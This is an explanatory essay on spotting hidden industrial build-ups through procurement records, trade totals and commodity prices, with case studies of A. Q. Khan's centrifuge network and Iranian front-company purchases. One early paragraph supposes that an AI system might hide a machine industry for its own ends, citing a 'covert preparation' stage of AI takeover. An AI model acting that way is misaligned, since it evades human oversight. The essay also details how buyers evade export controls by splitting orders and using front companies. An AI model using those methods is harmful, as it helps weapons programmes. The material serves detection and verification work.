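# Detecting hidden industrial growth through procurement networks, trade data and commodity prices

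## What would a hidden industry have to buy, and who would see it?

Covert industrial growth is an expansion of productive capacity whose scale or purpose the owner hides. Secret weapons programmes are the familiar case. A government that builds uranium centrifuges inside what looks like an ordinary factory still needs special metals, vacuum pumps, machine tools and electricity, and few countries make all of these at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, studies such purchases for signs of undeclared nuclear programmes. *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen 2009) explains the premise of this work, which is that anyone running an undeclared programme has to buy sensitive items on the open market, and those purchases leave traces that may give early warning.

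The same reasoning might apply to a machine industry, which does not yet exist. AI and robots would run it, and it could build most of its own equipment and therefore expand without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a whole set of factories that copies itself, with each factory making parts for the others' machines, because a single robot probably could not reproduce on its own.

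Whether such growth could stay hidden matters because a lead in it could be decisive. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, so a two-year head start would mean four times the production, including of weapons. A government might hide its build-out to protect that lead, and an AI system might do so for its own purposes. *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes a stage of "covert preparation" in a scenario of AI takeover.

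### Export controls in brief

Governments watch some goods more closely than others. Export-control lists name goods that sellers need a licence to send abroad, or to send to certain countries. These lists include weapons, but they would affect a hidden industry mainly through its purchases of dual-use goods, which have both civilian uses and uses in weapons or other controlled programmes. In *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, Mead gives mass spectrometers, lasers, pressure transducers and carbon fibre as examples of products that IAEA analysts look into case by case.

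A buyer who expects a refusal commonly turns to a front company or to diversion. A front company buys in its own name to hide the real customer. Diversion means sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared to the seller or the licensing authority. Buyers often combine the two by having a front company place the order from a country that attracts little suspicion, and the goods are then sent on. For this reason the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) sets common lists of goods and also calls for particular attention to re-export and end use.

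Lists also omit many relevant goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*, a law firm's note on American rules, includes connectors, relays, vacuum pumps and power supplies among the lightly controlled items that nuclear and missile organisations have sought. A clerk who only checks orders against a list will let most of these through. Tarvainen therefore puts more weight on companies that refuse a sale because the customer seems suspicious, even when the list allows it.

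### One machine tool, from enquiry to delivery

A five-axis milling machine, for example, can tilt and turn the tool or the workpiece as it cuts, which lets it produce complicated curved shapes. Aircraft makers and weapons programmes both need such machines. The steps below combine Japanese and American practices, which are broadly similar.

A buyer's first enquiry gives the supplier's sales office a name, an address, a model number and perhaps a stated use. The record remains even if the supplier refuses the sale. A record of a refused enquiry may be more useful than one of a completed sale, because the buyer will probably try another firm, and only someone who sees both enquiries can connect them. In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments to pass on unfilled enquiries and export denials. According to Tarvainen, it had approached about 20 states by the end of 2007, and several were voluntarily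 supplying information by 2009.

If the sale goes ahead, the buyer makes written promises. *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a guide from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA), reproduces the forms. In one, the buyer promises to use the machine only for civil purposes and to get the exporter's written consent before reselling or moving it. Another is an end-use certificate for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

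The licensing office comes next. This is METI in Japan and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the United States. *What's the deal with 5 axis export controls?*, an American manufacturer's explanation for its customers, describes the process in countries where the rule applies: the end user states in writing what the machine is for, the manufacturer applies for a licence for that one machine, and several government departments review both the use and the user. The licensing office therefore has a record of the machine's declared purpose, which most later record-keepers lack, though the declaration may be false.

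Paying for goods involves a bank, and what the bank learns depends on how the buyer pays. Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay once the seller presents papers proving shipment, so it handles those papers. Global Trade Review's *US deepens banks’ role in detecting export control violations* reports that American regulators expect banks in this business to have access to end-use certificates, contracts and export documents. With a plain wire transfer, a bank may learn little beyond the parties and the sum. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* still lists these transfers, and the interbank messages that accompany them, among the records in which a bank might notice something suspicious. After earlier alerts, banks filed suspicious-activity reports covering nearly $1 billion in transactions, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue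 Joint Notice*, and BIS agents drew leads from them.

A freight forwarder, the firm that arranges transport, then collects the invoice, shipping instructions and licence details, and often files the export declaration. BIS's *Freight forwarder guidance and best practices* asks forwarders to keep these papers and look for warning signs, such as a payer in a third country with no apparent link to the deal, a recipient whose business has no use for the goods, or a company whose address is a private house. The records are useful only if the forwarder keeps them. In 2009 the carrier DHL paid $9.4 million to settle a case that, according to BIS, involved hundreds of shipments to Iran, Sudan and Syria and failures to keep records.

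Customs officers can use the American export declaration to pick out suspicious shipments before they leave, one of the advantages claimed in the Federal Register's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2008), the rule that made electronic filing a general requirement. Statisticians add the same entry to the monthly trade figures, which cover more than 9,000 categories of export, according to the Census Bureau's *International Trade Data Systems (ITDS)*. Individual filings are confidential by law, according to the Census Bureau's *AESDirect User Guide* (2024), so an outside researcher can see the total for a category and a country but no names.

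After delivery, METI still knows which end users hold the Japanese machines, and the buyer's promises last until the machine is scrapped, according to JMTBA's *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024). The association asks dealers who visit a customer on other business to check whether the machine is still there, whether the owner has changed, and whether another company in the building does military work. Some machines have a detector that stops them from running if anyone moves them, so the owner has to call the maker's service office first.

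The electricity company would also have a record of a large site, though a single milling machine would not stand out in a factory's bill. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene in Texas needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle, $32 billion of construction and equipment, and about two years of building. Long before such a site runs, its owner has to ask someone for power or buy generators. Local offices hold records too, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's staff map data centres using building permits, other local legal documents and satellite images.

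So the evidence exists, but it is split among several parties. The supplier knows what the buyer claimed, the bank knows who paid, and the forwarder knows where the goods went. Only an investigator who collects these records would have all of it.

### Transactions, trade totals and prices

These records give rise to three kinds of trace, which differ in what an outsider can learn from them.

The record of a single transaction can identify a buyer. It lists names, dates, an address and a particular item, which an investigator can use to find a person or a building. But if the buyer is a front company, the record shows that company's name instead of the real buyer's. One transaction also shows little about a programme's size, and most of these records are private or confidential.

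If a country's imports of some category of machine triple in a year, anyone with access to the published figures can see it, and IAEA analysts compare such figures with what governments have declared about their nuclear activities. Trade totals don't show who bought the machines. They also hide detail by design, because customs offices sort goods by HS code (the number that classifies a traded good under the Harmonized System used worldwide), and one code can cover both a crude machine and a very precise one. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the general point that statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality, and that those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. Customs totals also leave out anything a country makes and uses at home.

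A market price can reveal a change in total demand, including demand from purchases that never cross a border. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because someone finds a new use for it or because a mine closes, and thousands of users economise without knowing which happened. This is a serious limitation for someone looking for a secret buyer, because a price rise identifies neither its cause nor the buyer, and a small buyer will not move the price at all.

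Procurement records, trade data and commodity prices are most useful together. An unusual price or trade total can suggest where to look, but only records of individual transactions can identify who is involved.

### Closure: how much the industry need not buy

All of these traces depend on purchases, and a machine industry might buy less by making more of its own inputs. Closure is the share of an industry's inputs, by value, that it makes for itself. An industry that uses $1 billion worth of inputs a year buys all of them if its closure is zero, but only $100 million worth if its closure is 90%. In general, purchases equal (1 − *c*) times total inputs, where *c* is closure.

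A hidden industry that made most of its own inputs would still have to buy whatever is hardest to make. A 1980 NASA summer study examined this question for a self-copying factory on the Moon. Its published report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), cites preliminary work suggesting that 90–96% closure was attainable for certain kinds of space manufacturing. The other 4–10% would be "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. By the report's calculations, a lunar factory could obtain more than 90% of the elements it needed by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product, but complete self-sufficiency would take between 45 and nearly 3,000 kilograms, depending on how many different elements the design required.

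Those percentages are by mass, but anyone tracking spending needs to know closure by value, which can be much lower. For example, a 100-tonne factory might make 95 tonnes of its own replacement, mostly frames and castings worth $5 a kilogram, and buy 5 tonnes of chips, bearings and instruments at $1,000 a kilogram. The home-made part is worth $475,000 and the bought part $5 million, so closure is 95% by mass but under 9% by value. These prices are invented, but the gap between the two measures is real because chips and instruments are light and expensive.

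Growth also makes an industry harder to hide. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) argue that near-complete closure is far easier than complete closure, since making chips takes heavy and sophisticated equipment, but that an industry short of full closure needs more and more outside supplies as it expands. In the example above, an industry with 90% closure starts by buying $100 million of inputs a year. If its closure stays the same, its purchases rise to $800 million after three doublings in size. During the fourth, they pass $1 billion, which is what an industry of the original size would buy with no closure at all. At 99% closure, purchases reach that level during the seventh doubling. High closure therefore only postpones large purchases. Full closure would prevent them, leaving customs officers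 and banks with very little evidence of the industry.

Until then, the makers of the hard items are the natural place to look. Two reports on how governments might check an international agreement on AI take a similar view of secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using suppliers' documents, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that covert projects would leave a substantial money trail in purchases of raw materials, chips and other components. Both are proposals, and neither tests how often such a search would succeed.

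### Detecting, recognising and stopping

Detecting a purchase means noticing it, recognising it means understanding what it is for, and interdicting it means stopping it, by refusing a licence, seizing a cargo or arresting a middleman. An authority can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. For example, before Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light in December 2003, the IAEA had detected weak indications of it but, as Tarvainen recalls, had no clear understanding of whether they were important. Some governments had been following the signs for longer and were not surprised by the revelation.

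The detection rate is the share of hidden activity that outsiders discover, whether or not they stop it. Hidden activity they fail to discover is a miss, and an innocent purchase they flag as suspicious is a false alarm. Even when misses are few, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 orders for machine tools come from hidden programmes, and that a screening rule catches 9 of those 10 but also flags 1% of the honest orders. Inspectors would then have about 1,009 orders to investigate, of which about 1,000 would be honest.

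Honest buyers can look much like front companies, because secrecy is common in lawful business. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes a landowner named Grosser, who received an offer for a farm from a man claiming to represent a "Fortune 100 company". The man would not give the company's name, the kind of development or even his own name, and produced a non-disclosure agreement instead. Electricity records can also mislead, because developers request far more power than they will ever use. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, requests for large connections in the United States exceeded a terawatt by 2026, and the vast majority were highly speculative.

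## How did A. Q. Khan's network obtain its goods, and what gave it away?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built his country's uranium enrichment plant with equipment from abroad and later sold the same technology to other governments. For almost thirty years he and his associates bought metal, machine tools and parts from ordinary companies. Police, inspectors and researchers have examined many of the network's records since it collapsed in 2003 and 2004, so it is possible to compare what outsiders could have noticed at each stage with what they did notice.

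Most of the trade was in gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube, called a rotor, so fast that the slightly lighter form of uranium needed for bombs begins to separate from the rest. Each machine separates very little, so a plant needs thousands of them, and its owner has to buy or make the same parts over and over.

### Pakistan's purchases in Europe

In 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European enrichment company. FDO had him translate secret documents on German centrifuges. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The buying had already begun that August, when a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge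 motors.

Few of the suppliers needed persuading. *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* (Broad, Sanger and Bonner, 2004), a New York Times investigation, quotes Khan recalling in 2001, "They literally begged us to buy their equipment." Two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Dutch officials had detected the purchase and had a fair idea of its purpose. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, describes how the government asked the companies not to go ahead. But it had no export ban to invoke, and the companies thought the order too big to turn down.

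The inverters attracted attention in Britain because Pakistan wanted a specification that suited only enrichment centrifuges, and this led to an official investigation. The affair was public by March 1980, when a written answer in the House of Lords mentioned a review of security rules "in the light of the Khan affair" (Hansard, 1980). The United States sent Germany dozens of complaints about dual-use exports to Pakistan, and German officials ignored many of them, according to a trade-journal editor whom Broad and colleagues interviewed.

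The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, after its intelligence services learned of the new enrichment plant at Kahuta. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Pakistan became too useful an ally to punish, and the United States waived the sanctions from 1981. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could produce weapons-grade uranium on a large scale, so detecting its purchases early had at most delayed the programme.

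### From buyer to seller

In the mid-1980s Khan began to order about twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan needed, intending to export the surplus. Simon Henderson, a journalist who followed Khan for years, told Broad and colleagues that Western officials had mentioned the excess orders to him at the time and could not explain them. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services completely missed his move into exporting because they believed Khan was working only for Pakistan's own bomb.

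This may be the most instructive failure in the case. The officials had a count of the purchases and an estimate of what the known programme required, and the two did not match, but it did not occur to them that there might be another customer.

Khan also had old machines to sell, because Pakistan was moving from its first model, the P-1, which had an aluminium rotor, to the faster P-2, which had a steel one. Iran became a customer around 1987. In 1994 or 1995, Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who handled much of the network's logistics, sent two containers of used centrifuges there. He later told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, according to a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Such a payment would not have appeared in bank records.

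Other signs were public. From 1987 Khan's laboratory published technical papers on centrifuge design. In 1999 a Pakistani government advertisement about nuclear export procedures listed gas centrifuges among the equipment for sale. A reporter for the defence publisher Jane's left an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000 with what appeared to be the laboratory's catalogue of nuclear products, although Pakistani intelligence denied it was genuine.

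Pakistan's export controls did not stop Khan. Lin notes in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* that the rules of 2000 automatically exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence. Khan apparently did not need the exemption, because hardly anyone supervised him. Breivik and Toft report that customs did not inspect his laboratory's incoming or outgoing cargo, so it had no inspection records of these shipments.

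### An order for a million parts

By Tahir's account, Libyan officials met Khan in Istanbul in 1997 and asked him for centrifuges. Their contact was probably older, since the IAEA concluded in 2008 that it had begun about a decade earlier than Libya first admitted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. The network first supplied 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 Libya received two P-2 centrifuges as demonstration models and ordered parts for another 10,000.

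A P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein (2005), in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, estimate that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. The price is uncertain. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British think tank RUSI, repeats a story from George Tenet, who was CIA director at the time. According to Tenet, the CIA believed Khan had charged $100 million, but the Libyans, when confronted with this figure, said they had thought the price was $200 million.

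Any single factory that made all this would have learned what it was for, so the network divided the work among about half a dozen main workshops in several countries. Each made the parts that suited its equipment. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets from imported subcomponents. Tradefin, a South African company, built the equipment that feeds gas into the centrifuges and draws it off. A workshop in Malaysia made stationary aluminium parts.

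The P-2 motor housing shows how far this division of labour went. In November 2001 the Malaysian firm bought partly machined aluminium for the housings from a dealer in Singapore and had it sent to a Swiss company, Kirag, which cut it to its final shape. The housings then went to Turkey, where another part of the network installed the motors. Each seller saw only a piece of metalwork and a buyer in a country with plenty of ordinary industry.

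The network also arranged a factory inside Libya, called Workshop 1001, to make components that Libya could not buy. This would have raised Libya's closure, as defined in the previous section, but the plan still required buying lathes, a furnace and other equipment, mostly from or through Spain and Italy. It also required training seven or eight Libyan technicians in Spain. The hardest parts remained a problem. Tradefin tried and failed to make the steel rotors, and a middleman who sought tubes for Workshop 1001 in South Africa came back without them, even though Libya had paid.

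### SCOPE and its aluminium

Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), in Shah Alam, Malaysia, is the best documented of the workshops. Breivik and Toft point out that the investigation was awkward for the police because the prime minister's son owned SCOPE's parent company. Still, the police report gives dates and quantities and includes copies of shipping papers.

Tahir offered the company what looked like a contract for oil and gas components. The parent company set up SCOPE in December 2001, with a permanent staff of about 30. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had recommended, installed machine tools from Britain, France and Taiwan, some of which he bought through his family's firms. The staff noticed that he collected each drawing as soon as a part was finished and erased the files from the computer, but they believed his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

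The police found that SCOPE had bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German dealer. They stressed that the metal was not on any control list and raised no concern. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, later obtained hundreds of Bikar's business papers, which partly contradict the police account. Its *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes a June 2002 invoice for high-strength tubes meant for P-1 rotors, a type of tube that is on dual-use lists and usually needs a licence. By 2007, however, no investigation had found Bikar guilty of an export offence.

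The correspondence reads like ordinary letters between a manufacturer and its supplier. In March 2002, for example, Bikar asked one of its brokers for a discount because about a fifth of the tubes were poor quality, and passed on SCOPE's drawings of the faults. The people involved wrote fairly openly and used their real names.

SCOPE's order was worth about 13 million ringgit, according to the police, or roughly $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. Laufer gives $13 million, as do Breivik and Toft, which looks like the same number with the wrong currency. They also say the contract was for 25,000 components. That may be the number investigators later seized, because the police list of seized parts adds up to 25,442. The whole order was probably larger. Albright and Hinderstein attribute 15% of Libya's components to SCOPE, which would be some 150,000 parts.

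### Dubai, Taranto and the cargo that got through

SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The police say that all four went to Aryash Trading Company, although they also found a delivery note addressed to Gulf Technical Industries. On Tinner's instructions, the goods on that note went instead to the Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, a strange destination for oil and gas parts. American regulators now ask freight forwarders to look for this kind of mismatch.

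The network used Dubai because goods could pass through its free zone with few checks. Workshops sent their products there under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged the goods for Libya. In 2003 someone relabelled the fourth SCOPE consignment as "used machinery" and put it aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. But the parts were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them.

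The ship passed through the Suez Canal and made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October 2003. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and he unloaded five. The police list of their contents includes 2,208 casings, enough for more than a fifth of the planned plant if each machine needed one. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004), the cargo did not appear on the ship's manifest.

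The parts were hard to identify even after they were found. Malaysian police showed photographs to specialists at two national nuclear bodies, who could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. They said such parts might fit many industrial or household machines, and that they would need to see much more of the assembly.

In May 2004 the IAEA reported that a container of P-2 components had reached Libya in March, after officials who searched the ship missed it. Libya, which had already renounced its weapons programme, reported the delivery itself. The Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) said the container came from Malaysia. A Reuters report in Business Recorder quoted an expert familiar with the investigation who said the parts had been assembled in Turkey, and Albright and Hinderstein agree. The Turkish origin is more likely, since it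 would also explain why people watching a Malaysian factory overlooked the container.

Tahir told the police that aluminium castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier had also travelled on the BBC China and reached Libya. He said that two weeks after the seizure he had sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators there through Dubai without any trouble. These claims rest on Tahir's word, and the police repeated them partly to cast doubt on the American and British operation.

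### How the intelligence services knew

British and American agencies picked up scattered clues during the 1990s that Khan was offering nuclear technology abroad. A presidential commission's *Case Study* of American intelligence on Libya found that by 2000 the agencies had information about shipments of centrifuge technology from Khan's network to that country. In April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, reported an incomplete picture of supplies to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By September it reported that the network was preparing for mass production.

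In March 2002 the committee knew that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia. This was about three months after SCOPE was set up and nine months before its first consignment left for Dubai. According to Broad and colleagues, the CIA penetrated the factory and learned of the fourth consignment as workers loaded it in August 2003.

Human sources did the most to expose the network. American analysts told the commission that penetrating the network had been critical to their understanding of Libya's nuclear programme, while technical collection, such as satellite images, had contributed little. Officials told Broad and colleagues that satellites had followed the shipment to Dubai. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because a satellite can follow a cargo once someone has identified it.

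Sources disagree about when Urs Tinner began working for the CIA and how the Americans learned about the BBC China. Some reports date Tinner's work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001, in which case the agency might have had a man in charge of production from the beginning. Swiss prosecutors say a formal relationship began in 2003, and ISIS thinks his concern for the quality of the tubes in March 2002 fits the later date better. IAEA officials have suggested that the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, told the Americans about the BBC China himself as a sign of good faith. Even if he did, the agencies had known about the supply line for years.

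### Ignorance, inaction and waiting

The table sets the main hints beside what officials did about them. Most of the dates come from Laufer and from Breivik and Toft.

| Date | Hint | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Khan asks suspicious questions at a Swiss trade show | Dutch authorities | Have FDO move him away from enrichment work; he leaves for Pakistan in December |
| Late 1970s | Order for 6,200 rotor tubes | Dutch government | Asks the suppliers to refrain; they deliver |
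| Late 1970s | Enquiry for inverters suited only to centrifuges | British authorities | Investigate |
| 1979 | Enrichment plant at Kahuta | United States | Cuts off aid, then waives the sanctions from 1981 |
| Mid-1980s | Orders for twice the parts Pakistan needs | Western intelligence services | Fail to find the reason |
| Early 1990s | Suspected help for Iran's centrifuge programme | Western intelligence services | Little |
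| 1995 | Iraqi memo about an offer from Khan in 1990 | International inspectors | Investigate without a firm result |
| 2000 | Centrifuge shipments to Libya | American and British intelligence | Keep watching |
| March 2001 | Suspicions about Khan's dealings | Pakistan's government | Forces him to retire; the network carries on |
| March 2002 | Production in Malaysia, management in Dubai | British intelligence | Keeps watching |
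| October 2003 | SCOPE's fourth consignment at sea | American and British intelligence | Have the ship diverted and seize five containers |
| March 2004 | Another container from the same ship | Libya | Reports its arrival |

Western services did not understand the double orders of the 1980s or know about the Turkish container. But for much of the rest of the time, someone in authority knew a good deal and lacked either the legal power or the will to act. The Dutch could not ban the sale of the rotor tubes, and Washington needed Pakistan in the war in Afghanistan. According to David Albright, a former IAEA inspector, American intelligence believed in the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran but did not have enough proof to win political support for acting.

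On two other occasions, American intelligence persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that monitoring could continue. Laufer dates these requests to the late 1970s and early 1980s, while Breivik and Toft place one before Khan left the Netherlands. He kept visiting the country during the 1980s, even after a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for espionage. The conviction was overturned on a technicality in 1985. Officials in Europe and the United States said the CIA hoped to learn about his methods and contacts. If so, it learned too little to recognise his export business when it began.

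The wait between 2000 and 2003 was more productive. Investigators identified suppliers, banks and shipping companies, and the British government delayed action so that its agencies could map the whole network, including its other customers. By January 2003 the Joint Intelligence Committee was becoming particularly worried about Libya's progress. The seizure came nine months later. RUSI explains that it also gave the two governments evidence they could show to others, because the boxes proved what Khan was doing without revealing who had informed on him.

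Waiting was risky, because during those years Libya received almost two tonnes of uranium gas and the blueprints for a nuclear weapon. Libya could do little with them, and much of its equipment barely left the packing crates, but with a more competent customer the same delay might have been very dangerous. American analysts had expected Libya to make more progress. In 2001 they moved their estimate of the earliest date for a Libyan bomb from 2015 to 2007, and *Case Study* found that they had often equated buying equipment with being able to use it.

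The time from the first hints to the network's end therefore depends on the starting point. Pakistan began buying 28 years before the BBC China docked at Taranto, and Western services first suspected help for Iran more than a decade before the ship docked. They had good sources on the Libyan deal from the spring of 2000, about three and a half years before the docking, and deliberately waited for most of that time.

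### What ordinary trade records could have revealed

Names were probably the best clue in the commercial paperwork. Bikar, a metal dealer in Singapore, addressed its June 2002 invoice to Urs Tinner, whose father Friedrich had earlier been suspected of supplying centrifuge items to Pakistan and Iraq. According to Breivik and Toft, most of the middlemen active in the 1990s had already been investigated or convicted in the 1980s for supplying Pakistan. An investigator who compared Bikar's customers with the old case files might well have noticed Tinner's name. But Bikar's papers were private, and no investigator had a reason to ask for them.

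Specifications and quantities had worked well for detecting Pakistan's early purchases, when the buyers were asking for rotor tubes and special inverters. They could still work in April 2003, when German authorities intercepted a cargo of aluminium tubing bound for North Korea whose measurements suggested it was for P-2 centrifuge casings. The Libyan order left fewer such clues because the network had divided it so finely. Most Western countries controlled exports of complete centrifuges and their major parts, but not the simple components.

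The papers at SCOPE also recorded the shipments only as far as Dubai. Malaysian police found nothing in them to show that the goods were going on to Libya, and only Tahir and Tinner are said to have known the arrangements. Other deliveries never entered commercial trade. According to Tahir, uranium gas and complete centrifuges were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya.

National statistics would have been even less useful. SCOPE's exports were worth a few million dollars over nine months, in a country with a large manufacturing sector. Its 300 tonnes of aluminium came from a world market of tens of millions of tonnes a year and could not have affected the price. The complete order was worth $100–200 million, which was large for a smuggling ring, but it was spread over several years and many kinds of goods.

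Informants revealed the customer, the purpose and how the workshops were connected, which none of these records showed. But their information was incomplete. For example, the agencies knew about the Malaysian parts but not the Turkish parts on the same ship.

Investigators have not been able to account for all of Libya's order, even with access to the network's records. An IAEA official told Arms Control Today in June 2004 that the Libyans said some components they had ordered never arrived. A State Department official quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2005) thought the suppliers might have cheated Libya, the goods might have gone back to the sender, or someone else might have them. American and British officials worried at the time that Khan had a fourth customer they had not identified.

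## How do Iranian front companies buy, and what has exposed them?

Iran bought its first centrifuges from Khan's network, but private traders have since obtained many of the foreign goods its weapons programmes need. American prosecutors have charged some of these traders, and the emails, invoices and payments in the charges show how individual purchases went from order to delivery.

### The usual structure

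A purchase typically starts with an end user, often a factory or laboratory under Iran's defence ministry or the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army. The end user gives its order to a procurement agent, who works for profit. The agent places the order through a front company in a transit country such as China or Turkey, and it may pass through several companies before reaching the supplier, usually an ordinary manufacturer. According to the *Iran Ballistic Missile Procurement Advisory* of the U.S. Departments of Commerce, State, Treasury and Justice, brokers deal directly with one another to keep the Iranian end user out of the transaction.

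One well-documented case concerns pressure transducers. Many industries use these gauges, and enrichment plants need them to regulate the gas in centrifuges. The end user was Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran company that supplied Iran's enrichment plants. Its agent, Seyed Jamili, had been buying Chinese-made parts from the trader Sihai Cheng since 2005, and had told him in 2007 that they were for a "very big" and "secret" project. In February 2009 Jamili asked for better transducers, and Eyvaz specified a model made by MKS Instruments in Massachusetts.

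The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* reports that an employee at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary set up two shell companies to pose as customers, and that colleagues put the names of real Chinese companies on other orders. Headquarters believed the orders were genuine and used them to apply for American export licences, so the licensing office had proper paperwork that named false customers. Sihai Cheng sent the transducers on to Tehran in small batches. He supplied 1,185 of them between 2009 and 2011, according to the American immigration and customs agency's announcement, *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*.

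Prosecutors charged him in November 2013. It is unclear what led them to him, but it may have been an earlier case at the same office. In May 2012 American agents had arrested the Shanghai sales manager, who later admitted supplying $6.5 million of transducers to unauthorised customers. A public photograph also showed Iran's president at the Natanz enrichment plant, standing beside centrifuges fitted with MKS transducers. Anyone who recognised the transducers could tell that Iran had obtained them, but not who had sold them.

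### Carbon fibre, missile parts and drone chips

Carbon fibre can be used in centrifuge rotors and missile nose cones, as well as in many civilian products. *An Iranian Plot to Acquire Carbon Fiber* (Bodetti, 2019) reconstructs three attempts to buy it in the United States. Hamid Reza Hashemi ran the front company, HB Composites, which advertised Iranian oil and petrochemical companies as its partners. Ali Reza Shokri, an IRGC member, was the link to the end user, and Behzad Pourghannad guaranteed the payments.

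A shipment bought in 2008 apparently reached Iran through Europe and Dubai. British authorities stopped a second shipment, of only 1.5 kilograms, in 2009. Prosecutors charged Hashemi and a Turkish broker in October 2012. But Shokri tried again in 2013, signing contracts for five tons of one grade and several thousand kilograms of two others. A grand jury indicted him, Pourghannad and a third man that July, so investigators must have obtained evidence of the new deal within months. Germany arrested Pourghannad in 2017 and extradited him two years later. Shokri was still at large in November 2019.

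Li Fangwei, better known as Karl Lee, was a much larger supplier. From 2006 until at least 2014, he used a network of Chinese companies to sell gyroscopes, accelerometers, graphite, special steel and aluminium alloy to Iran's missile industry. The Manhattan district attorney charged him in April 2009 with 118 counts of misusing New York banks, and federal prosecutors also charged him in 2014. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the United States had seized nearly $7 million used by his front companies. China objected to the charges.

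Karl Lee may have been in a Chinese prison since 2019, but one of his companies, Sinotech Dalian, went on trading. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes a US indictment of Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of the company, for supplying Iran with a dense graphite used in rocket nozzles. The alleged scheme ran from March 2019 to September 2022, although the United States had sanctioned the company in 2014. Documentary makers who entered its factory in August 2021 found rusted machines and nobody at work, but Krzyzaniak thinks the factory was active, partly because a satellite image from that October shows a truck at the raw-material warehouse.

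Hossein Hatefi Ardakani bought electronics for the IRGC's drones, and his Chinese partner Gary Lam arranged the shipments. Bodetti and Krzyzaniak (2024) explain in *The Convergence and Evolution of Two Networks Supplying Iran's UAV Program* that Ardakani never asked for more than ten of an item at a time. In one deal, Lam obtained ten high-frequency transistors through unwitting firms in Canada and Hong Kong. When an American manufacturer refused to send two signal converters to China, a French company that knew nothing of the scheme ordered them instead. A record of the refused order might have exposed the French company's order.

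### A case with a known first clue

The case of Ghobad Ghasempour, an Iranian-born Canadian, is unusual because accounts of it identify what started the investigation. The Wisconsin Project's *Illicit Procurement Network Used Firms in China, Portugal, and Turkey* covers his purchases for an engineering company in Isfahan. In September 2013, the company asked for an American system for measuring thin coatings. The system left the United States in May 2014, and Dutch officers intercepted it in June. After hearing of the interception, American customs investigators in San Diego began to look into Modo, the Chinese front company that had bought the system.

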